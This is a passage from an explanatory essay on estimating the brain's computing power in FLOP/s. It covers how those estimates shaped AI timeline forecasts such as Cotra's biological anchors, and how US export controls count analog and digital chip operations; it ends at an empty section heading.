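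The fourth method uses communication. One version, from the research group AI Impacts, measures it in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that the standard test has a computer search a large random graph, which forces it to send information along every edge. A brain can't take the test, but it is a network, so one can treat each synapse as an edge and each arriving spike as a traversal. AI Impacts estimates that the brain manages 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

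AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts this to FLOP/s using eight supercomputers, which had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. That is about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS, so the brain would come to 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The weak point is the assumption that brains have the same balance of arithmetic and communication as supercomputers, which AI Impacts did not investigate. This balance varies even among digital chips. NVIDIA's H100 has eight times as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as its H20, and the brain differs from both chips much more than they differ from each other.

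### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at below 10%. The two figures are a factor of a million apart, which leaves much room for answers in between. He calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

He cautions that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would also need enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its arithmetic units busy, as well as the right software, which may be very hard to create. Training a system also takes far more computing than running it. He adds that 10¹⁵ isn't a minimum, because evolution built the brain under constraints that engineers don't have, and a better design might need less.

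### Levels of detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's own processes into software. This is a stricter goal than Carlsmith's, because he would accept any program that does the same tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a separate figure for each level of detail. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, participants favoured levels from spiking networks to the metabolome. The table lists the 2008 figures, as AI Impacts reports them, beside Carlsmith's.

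| What the model tracks | Source | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per arriving spike | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| 100 FLOPs per arriving spike | Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons and synapses in a spiking network | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each cell (electrophysiology) | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²² |
| The same, plus the cell's chemistry (metabolome) | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁵ |
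| Random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10⁴³ |

Each of these totals is the number of items the model tracks, multiplied by the updates per second and the FLOPs per update. A finer model has more items and usually has to update them more often, so the total rises quickly. The totals are also rough. For example, Carlsmith points out that 10¹⁵ items, 1,000 updates per second and 10 FLOPs per update should give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the spiking network, ten times the published figure.

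Better measurements of the brain might not settle which level is right. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They could observe and change any part of it, but the methods did not reveal how it processes information. Neuroscientists face a harder problem, since they can record only some of a brain's neurons at once and usually don't know what task a group of neurons is performing. The worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations.

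With so little evidence, experts rely on default assumptions. Some start with a simple model of the brain and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full biological detail and want proof before they drop any of it. The choice of starting point can change the FLOP/s estimate by many orders of magnitude.

### What one neuron computes

The same disagreement appears in models of a single neuron. This table uses compute requirements that Carlsmith collected, and its last column multiplies each one by 10¹¹ neurons.

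| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | 5,000 to 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer neural network | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

The neural network comes from work that David Beniaguev and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2021. They trained networks to predict how a detailed simulation of a neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would respond to random inputs. Predicting the simulated neuron's spikes to the nearest millisecond took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. This network does about 10 million multiply-accumulates for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 20 billion FLOP/s.

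Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules that let current into the cell. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This is good evidence that a biological neuron can respond to its inputs in more complicated ways than an artificial one does.

The result is weaker evidence that the brain needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The researchers describe the network's size as an upper bound, because a much smaller one may predict equally well. They also required very precise predictions of both the spikes and the voltage, and the brain may not depend on that precision. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing directly whether a real neuron can learn a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that it could.

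A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, whose shape is a reason to expect a lower FLOP count. Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested that each branch mostly adds up its own inputs and applies some simple function to the sum. If each addition counts as 1 FLOP and the function as 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches needs 1,010 FLOPs. With ten branches of 100 inputs each, the branches need 1,100 FLOPs and combining their results takes another 20, for a total of 1,120, only 11% more. However, the neuron needs these calculations only when spikes arrive. If a model has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, the branches could raise the FLOP count a hundredfold or more.

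A complicated cell sometimes computes something simple. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think its electrical behaviour computes logarithms, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do that arithmetic directly, without simulating the currents. For most neurons in the cortex, nobody knows whether a similar shortcut exists.

### Simulating and performing

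The number of FLOPs needed to simulate a system can be very different from the number the system can perform. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven decimal digits. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers on paper takes 49 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. Someone who finishes in 200 seconds performs 0.005 FLOP/s.

The conversion rate between brains and FLOP/s can depend on which is replacing the other. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might replace one person, but it would take 2 × 10¹⁷ people with pencils to replace the computer's arithmetic. The pencil figure is a bad measure of what a brain can do because it leaves out everything else the brain does while the person multiplies, such as reading handwriting, guiding a hand and noticing the kettle boiling.

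The FLOP/s needed to simulate a system can overstate its capability just as badly. Suppose a program simulates ten litres of turbulent water as a grid of one-millimetre cubes, with 1,000 updates a second and 100 FLOPs per cube per update. It needs 10¹² FLOP/s to run in real time. With cubes a tenth as wide and updates ten times as frequent, it needs 10¹⁶, more than Carlsmith's central figure for a human brain, even though the water can't solve any problems. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the neural network that predicts a neuron. A supercomputer may be necessary to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can.

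The 6502, a processor whose abilities we know, shows how large the error can be. It has about 3,500 transistors and typically ran at a million cycles a second. If we allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle, simulating it takes 3.5 billion FLOP/s. The processor itself could add at most about 500,000 pairs of small integers a second. It had no floating-point circuits, and software that did the same job managed a few thousand FLOP/s at best. Using the simulation figure as the chip's performance would therefore overstate it by a factor of about a million. Carlsmith mentions this kind of overestimate as one reason the brain may need fewer FLOP/s than his range suggests.

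None of this makes his estimate wrong, because he asked only how much computation would be enough. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a 2023 forum post, praises him for estimating the computation needed to model the brain and not claiming to measure how much the brain itself performs.

### The dispute over synaptic operations

Jacob Cannell claims that synapses perform operations comparable to a chip's. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency for a computer of its size. He counts each spike at a synapse as roughly one analog multiplication, or a few operations at most, and concludes that the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ low- to medium-precision multiply-adds per second.

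To support this, Cannell calculates that an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles to keep random noise small enough, and says that a similar number of ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse transmits a spike. The 100,000 figure fits the rule that each extra bit of analog precision takes four times the resources, since 4⁸ is about 65,000. But many synapses are less precise than 8 bits, and the similar particle counts don't show that the neuron uses all the precision available.

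Critics object that a synapse doesn't perform floating-point operations in the sense that a digital chip does. A user can give a chip any pairs of numbers to multiply, get correct answers, and supply different numbers a second later. A synapse responds only to spikes from one neuron, its weight changes only through learning, and its output is noisy. The critics also argue that a rating should apply to the whole system. Developers can often remove many of an artificial network's connections without changing its behaviour much, and the same may be true of the brain. If so, a count of synaptic events includes many that contribute nothing to thought.

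Cannell replies that neural networks don't need exact arithmetic on arbitrary numbers. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a discussion thread, he notes that AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 and then 8, and predicts they will end up at about 4 bits, similar to the brain. A synapse stores a weight, applies it to an incoming signal and adjusts it during learning, and those are the operations an artificial network needs. He regards the brain's use of its synapses, including any wasted work, as a question about software. A badly written program can also waste most of a GPU's operations, and people still quote the GPU's peak throughput.

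An analog memory array also multiplies only by its stored weights, and imprecisely, yet engineers rate it in TOPS and the rating is useful. So the inability to multiply arbitrary numbers isn't a decisive objection to Cannell's rating of the brain. But engineers can test an array by writing a known matrix into it and comparing the result with a digital chip's. They can also run a whole model on it and measure the score. Nobody can write chosen weights into a brain, so Cannell's rating hasn't been tested this way. He may be right about what a synapse does, but it doesn't follow that thinking requires 10¹⁵ of those operations a second.

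His claim about efficiency depends on the same conversion. A commenter in the prize thread doubted that a synapse could be anywhere near the physical limit, because every spike moves thousands of molecules and ions that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse would be very wasteful if it did only a one-bit logical operation, but that it does much more. The energy per spike is the same on either view, but they disagree about how much computing the synapse does with it.

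If Carlsmith's range is misused as a performance rating, the brain's apparent efficiency depends heavily on which figure is chosen. At 20 watts, a brain rated at 10¹³ FLOP/s would deliver 0.5 TOPS per watt, a ninth of the 4.5 that Microsoft gives for recent GPUs. At 10¹⁷, it would be about 1,100 times as efficient as the GPUs. A claim that the brain is more efficient than a chip therefore needs to compare them on a task that both can do. Otherwise, it mostly reflects the chosen conversion.

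Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the right figure for the brain, it also leaves out memory. An H100 peaks at almost exactly that many 16-bit FLOP/s. But at the 5 bits per synapse that Cannell assumes, the brain's synapses would fill 60 to 600 terabytes, as much as the memory of about 800 to 8,000 H100s. He estimated that NVIDIA's GPUs from 2021 had the combined FLOP/s of about 5 million brains. A commenter in the prize thread suggested that the same GPUs might have the memory of only 5,000 brains.

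## How much do AI forecasts depend on comparing brains with computers?

Early forecasters expected human-level AI when a computer matched the brain's FLOP/s. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the same figure to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI. Her forecast date depends less on the brain figure when available compute grows quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold error in the amount required moves the date by only about four years, but at slower growth it could move the date by 25 years. A leading group of forecasters has since replaced the brain comparison with trends in what AI systems can do.

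### Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that rate by about 2010. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he predicted human-level AI in 2010 on supercomputers and in 2030 on personal computers. Supercomputers reached that rate in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but no human-level AI followed.

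Ten years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised the figure to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He also argued that the arrival of human-like machines would depend on price. The largest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of the brain, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine for work any person could do. Human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

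Computer performance was doubling about every year at the time, so the tenfold increase in his brain figure added a little over three years to the forecast. The same performance would take about 14 years to fall in price from $20 million to $1,000.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a similar fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

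Ray Kurzweil used a figure 200 times as high, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. An H100 has about a twentieth of that throughput and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Yet Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is close to many current forecasts. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

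The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good track record. That judgement is provisional because it rests mainly on comparing old forecasts with newer ones. The record also gives little support to any particular estimate of the brain's computing power, since Kurzweil's date still looks reasonable even though his hardware forecast missed by a factor of several hundred.

### Cotra's biological anchors

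Training an AI means running it many times. Carlsmith's example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about 5 million games of Go. Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used six hypotheses she called biological anchors, which Epoch AI explains in a guide to her report.

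| Anchor | Assumption about training | Role of the brain's FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | Multiplied by about a billion seconds |
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | The AI computes as much per second as a brain and needs as much data as scaling laws predict for its size | Sets both the compute per second and the size of the model |
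| Genome | The AI computes as much per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Sets the compute per second |
| Evolution | It takes as much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | Requires a similar conversion for simpler animals |

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, 32 years of life come to about 10²⁴ FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus took 16 times that, and the model did not transform the world. Either AI training uses compute less efficiently than a growing child does, or the FLOP/s figure for the brain is too low.

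The three neural-network anchors differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A person who misreads a word may find out within a second, but a bad business plan can take a year to fail. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where *F* is the FLOPs per second of experience, *H* is the horizon in seconds and *D* is the number of training examples. Suppose *F* is 10¹⁵ and the model needs 10¹³ examples. Training then takes 10²⁸ FLOPs with a one-second horizon, 3.6 × 10³¹ with a one-hour horizon and about 3 × 10³⁵ with a one-year horizon.

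According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra gave the short, medium and long horizons weights of 15%, 30% and 20%. The other three anchors shared 25%, and she kept 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

She then projected when a developer could afford each amount, using trends in the price of computing, the willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's blog post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

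### The cost of a wrong conversion

If the true compute requirement is higher than the estimate by some factor, the forecast is late by the time it takes available compute to grow by that factor:

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\log(\text{error factor})}{\log(\text{growth factor per year})}$$

An error of a factor of 1,000 means a delay of 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold each year (log₁₀ 1,000 ÷ log₁₀ 5, or 3 ÷ 0.70), and 25 years if compute doubles every two and a half years.

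| Error in required compute | Fivefold growth a year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 (the width of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) | 5.7 years | 33 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 50 years |
| 10¹³ (from 10¹² to 10²⁵, nearly the full range of published brain figures) | 19 years | 108 years |

For the lifetime and genome anchors, an error in the brain's estimated FLOP/s causes an equal error in the estimate of required compute. For the neural-network anchors, the error in compute can be much larger. If the brain estimate is 1,000 times too low, the estimated model size is also 1,000 times too low, and if training data should grow in proportion to model size, so is the estimate of *D*. The estimate of training compute is then a million times too low, and the delay doubles to nearly nine years at the fast rate and 50 at the slow one.

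Fast growth in compute may not last long enough to make up for such an error. Suppose a forecaster expects developers to have enough compute in three years, but after four years growth slows from fivefold a year to a doubling every two and a half years. If the requirement turns out to be 1,000 times higher, the fourth year of growth covers a factor of 5, and the remaining factor of 200 takes about 19 more years.

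### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks comparing brains with computers can't narrow down when human-level AI will arrive, even if the estimate of the brain's computation is right. He argues this in an imaginary dialogue that runs from Moravec's forecast to Cotra's. The brain uses about 20 watts, but he says nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because computers and brains use energy too differently. He argues that they also use computation too differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about how brains compute.

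On his account, the date depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but have no comparable graph for the other two. The brain gives one data point, the computing power that evolution needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

He is nevertheless confident that an AI could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible. It is also easier for precise hardware to imitate noisy hardware than the reverse. For example, adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors, because synapses are noisier.

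These asymmetries suggest that the brain figure overestimates what AI requires, but they don't show by how much. Yudkowsky thinks the size of the overestimate depends on what engineers know, and that the requirement falls every year as they learn more.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that the anchors are more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a date. He argued that by the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. This argument depends on engineers using computation about as well as evolution did, which Karnofsky thought likely, and it can hold even if computers don't work like brains.

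He also accepted the energy comparison in principle. If AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had gained insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, he would have wanted a forecast based on watts. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions than power use did.

On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky highlights two conclusions that depend on fewer of the detailed estimates. AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the brain's within about a decade, and the training compute required by even Cotra's most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century. He used the anchors to adjust a forecast and did not think they should change the mind of someone who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons.

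Yudkowsky answered that an upper bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that scaling up the GPT architecture would stop producing large gains at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against his suspicion. But developers also added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so this isn't a clean test of scaling alone. Evolution's compute is a particularly doubtful bound, because repeating evolution would also require a simulated world for the creatures to evolve in.

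The conversion problem is more manageable if the forecast is read as an upper bound, as Karnofsky does. Overestimating the brain's FLOP/s makes the bound later than necessary but still correct, while underestimating it can make the bound wrong. Carlsmith therefore asks the right question for setting a bound, which is how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against using the median as a prediction than against using the forecast as an upper bound.

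### Cotra's forecast after six years

Cotra's median now looks late to many forecasters, and the brain figure doesn't seem to be the main reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

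Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model. She relied largely on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold because a benchmark that many researchers target directly might improve faster than AI in general. Epoch AI's figure is about 3-fold a year.

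Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOPs. If transformative AI required 10³⁵, effective compute would reach that level in about 22 years growing 3.6-fold a year, or 12 years growing 10.7-fold. The error in the growth rate therefore moves the date by about ten years. A thousandfold change in the requirement moves it by about five years at the lower rate and three at the higher.

The choice of anchor also mattered little. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from a later date to 2043. With Epoch AI's growth figures, his model gives 2030, even though it still bases its compute requirement on the brain.

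Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten guesses that it is probably earlier now.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project says that trends in benchmark results are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain about how much compute advanced AI will need. Its forecasts focus on the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In 2026 the group used three methods to estimate when it might arrive, all based on AI systems that run on digital hardware.

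Some AI forecasts use task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from their earlier estimate of 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to reach, at 80% success, from three years to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

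In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added coding speed-up, which is how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

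The current speed-up is hard to measure, however. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which is probably too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4 times, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 puts the date around May 2029, and starting from 4 puts it around September 2027.

In the same August update, the group added a method based on revenue. They assumed that the leading developer's revenue grows tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guessed how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but they acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

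### The remaining role of compute

None of these measures requires counting FLOPs, but the forecasts still depend on FLOP counts. The AI Futures Project uses task length and revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need. It also estimates this from coding speed-up, by calibrating its model to the current speed-up and its growth rate. It then projects how fast effective compute will grow, taking into account the supply of chips for training and experiments, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI.

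*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates what would happen if chip production, energy or investment fell short. It proposes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would stretch a four-month doubling time for task length to eight months. The paper's compute data cover only OpenAI and involve guesses about which GPUs it used, how busy they were and what they cost. Compute and task length both rose steadily from 2018 to 2025, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

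The AI Futures Project has become wary of compute as a measure of capability. It calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. It still assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, with software improvements adding more.

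### A shift to analog hardware

A large shift to analog hardware would disrupt the compute trend more than the capability trends. Forecasters can measure whether an AI on analog chips can do a task that takes a person eight hours without knowing how many FLOPs it used. To relate capability to compute, however, they would need to convert analog computation into FLOPs, and errors in that conversion would look like changes in algorithmic progress.

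Suppose a developer adds analog chips that do nine times as many operations as its digital ones, and each analog operation is half as useful as a digital one. Counting all operations equally gives a tenfold increase in compute, but the useful increase is only 5.5-fold. Capability would rise less than a forecaster using the tenfold figure expected, so algorithmic progress would appear to slow down. If the forecaster ignored the analog chips, algorithmic progress would appear to jump 5.5-fold. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth reported by Astral Codex Ten, the first error equals about three months of progress and the second nearly nine.

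These errors distort the slope only while the share of analog hardware is changing. Once the share settles, the trend line has the right slope again but remains too high or too low. A forecaster who extrapolated from the transition years could be badly wrong.

Analog chips could also change the capability measures. They are currently better suited to running models than to training them, so they might make AI coding assistants cheaper without making the underlying models more capable. Engineers could then use the assistants more, which would raise the coding speed-up. Revenue could rise or fall, depending on whether lower prices attracted enough extra use. Task length might fall, because noise harms long answers more than short ones, so METR would need to test models on the hardware that customers use.

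None of this is likely to affect a forecast for 2028 or 2030. The largest network that anyone has trained in physical analog memory appears to have had only 204,900 weights, and analog chips that could train a frontier model are far from production. But in December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after 2085. By then analog hardware might be common and compute might be growing much more slowly, so a thousandfold conversion error could again shift a forecast by decades.

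## How have US export controls counted analog and digital operations?

Export controls based on chip performance must set in advance how many digital operations an analog one is worth. In October 2022, the United States counted each analog operation as an 8-bit digital one. A year later it dropped that conversion and wrote its limits for "digital processing units", so it is unclear whether the multiplications in an analog array still count. The ambiguity has probably made little difference so far, because the analog chips researchers have built are well below the limits.

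### The factor of 8

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added entry 3A090 to the list of goods that need an export licence, to keep China from buying chips that could help with military AI and weapons design. The entry covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting working memory, and that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance.

For digital circuits, the score was TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For analog circuits, and for those with more than two signal levels, it was TOPS multiplied by 8. If a chip had both kinds, the exporter added the scores. For example, a chip with 400 TOPS of analog arithmetic (3,200) and 100 TOPS of 16-bit digital arithmetic (1,600) would just reach the limit of 4,800.

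Suppose an analog chip performs 700 TOPS. Its score is 700 × 8, or 5,600, so it needs a licence if its connections are fast enough. But if noise leaves it with only four effective bits, its arithmetic is no more precise than that of a digital chip performing 700 TOPS at 4 bits. The digital chip scores 700 × 4, or 2,800, and needs no licence under 3A090.

For Phi-3-mini on simulated analog arrays, a bit-length factor of 4 is closer to right than 8, but 8 is about right for the optical machine PACE.

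A fixed factor is also much easier to apply, because an exporter needs only the TOPS figure from the brochure. An analog chip's effective bits depend on how it reads its arrays and how long ago it stored the weights, so under a rule based on effective bits, a chip could be above the limit when new and below it a week later. Its maker would also have a reason to report low precision.

No analog chip described so far would have come close to the limit. IBM's HERMES chip, at 63.1 TOPS, scores 505, and Lightmatter's optical processor, at 65.5 TOPS, scores 524.

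### Operations in an analog unit

The notes to the 2022 entry listed the kinds of computing unit it covered, including analog multipliers, spiking units and units that use memristors or light. Under these notes, each time a unit updated an output from *N* inputs counted as 2*N* − 1 operations.

The formula 2*N* − 1 looks like the strict count for a sum of *N* products. A column of 256 devices in a memory array does 256 multiplications and 255 additions, or 511 operations. But under the notes, each adjustable weight also counted as an input. With 256 inputs and 256 weights, *N* becomes 512 and the count rises to 1,023, about twice what engineers would normally report.

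On that reading, a chip advertised at 350 TOPS would count as 700 and exceed the limit. But under another note, exporters had to assume the highest rate the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, presumably 350. The choice between these notes makes a twofold difference, as does the choice between four bits and eight.

The rate also had to be the theoretical maximum, with every unit working at once. This overstates the throughput of spiking chips, which save energy because most of their neurons are inactive at any moment. If only 5% of inputs normally spike at each step, the theoretical maximum is about 20 times the chip's actual rate.

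*Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) puts the analog limit at 38,400 TOPS, which is 4,800 multiplied by 8. Under the entry's wording, the exporter multiplies the chip's TOPS by 8 and compares the result with 4,800, which implies a limit of 600 TOPS. The paper's figure is therefore 64 times too high. The paper also lists the 600 GB/s connection threshold as an alternative to the performance limits, although the entry required both.

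Gupta and Reddie's main argument holds despite these mistakes. They warned that limits based on general-purpose GPUs would miss chips built for particular kinds of AI model, such as Cerebras' WSE-2, a wafer-sized digital chip with 40 GB of fast memory on the wafer. Keeping data on the chip reduces the need for fast connections to other chips, and they say that the WSE-2 fell below the 2022 limits. An analog in-memory chip also keeps its weights on the chip. If its connections were slower than 600 GB/s, it could have had any number of TOPS without needing a licence under 3A090.

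They recommended using MLPerf results, the roofline model and utilisation measurements to set better limits. They also wanted the government to update the limits every two years and reconsider the measures every five years.

### Total processing performance

Companies complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It replaced the old score with total processing performance, or TPP:

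$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 follows the convention of counting each one as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8, or 4,800. So does one that performs 150 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second (2 × 150 × 16). A data sheet would list the first chip at 600 TOPS at 8 bits and the second at 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits.

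The new definition also fixed a problem with bit length. The 2022 definition used the bit length of the longest input or output. Digital chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running sum in 32 bits, so a literal reader could have counted these as 32-bit operations. TPP uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

If a chip supports several formats, the controls use its highest TPP. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, because halving the bit length doubles its speed. NVIDIA's GB300 does six times as many operations per second in 4-bit format as in 16-bit, so its 4-bit TPP is 1.5 times its 16-bit TPP.

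Under TPP, a 4-bit operation therefore counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. The training experiments described earlier suggest that it is worth at least half. A chip designed for 4-bit training could be more useful than its TPP implies, although it would also lose some of its peak speed in practice.

US officials had once moved in the opposite direction, away from counting operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that an older performance measure included these operations, which had become common in cheap processors, and so overstated a computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. By 2022 the government was also concerned about AI, for which short numbers are very useful.

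### Performance density

The 2023 entry no longer required fast connections between chips. (In a reply to one comment in the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had kept this requirement, but the new text does not include it.) Chip designers had responded to the 2022 rule by disabling some connections or processor cores and selling the slower versions in China, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The bureau had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI as the controlled ones.

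Without a further test, a buyer could also get around a limit on each chip by combining many small ones. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The entry now has two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
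| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Suppose a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 mm² into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,600 but still has a density of 6, so all three remain in the upper tier. Chips below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

Designers can keep a chip just below such limits, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and the limit is 2,400. Its die is roughly 800 mm², so its density is about 3, and the limit is 3.2.

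A chip's area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes further guidance on this calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) addresses whether to leave out the area of static memory on a logic die. Such questions matter more for an in-memory chip, which does its arithmetic in the memory. If a chip is made using an older process with flat transistors, the area that counts is zero and the density is undefined.

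### Analog arrays after 2023

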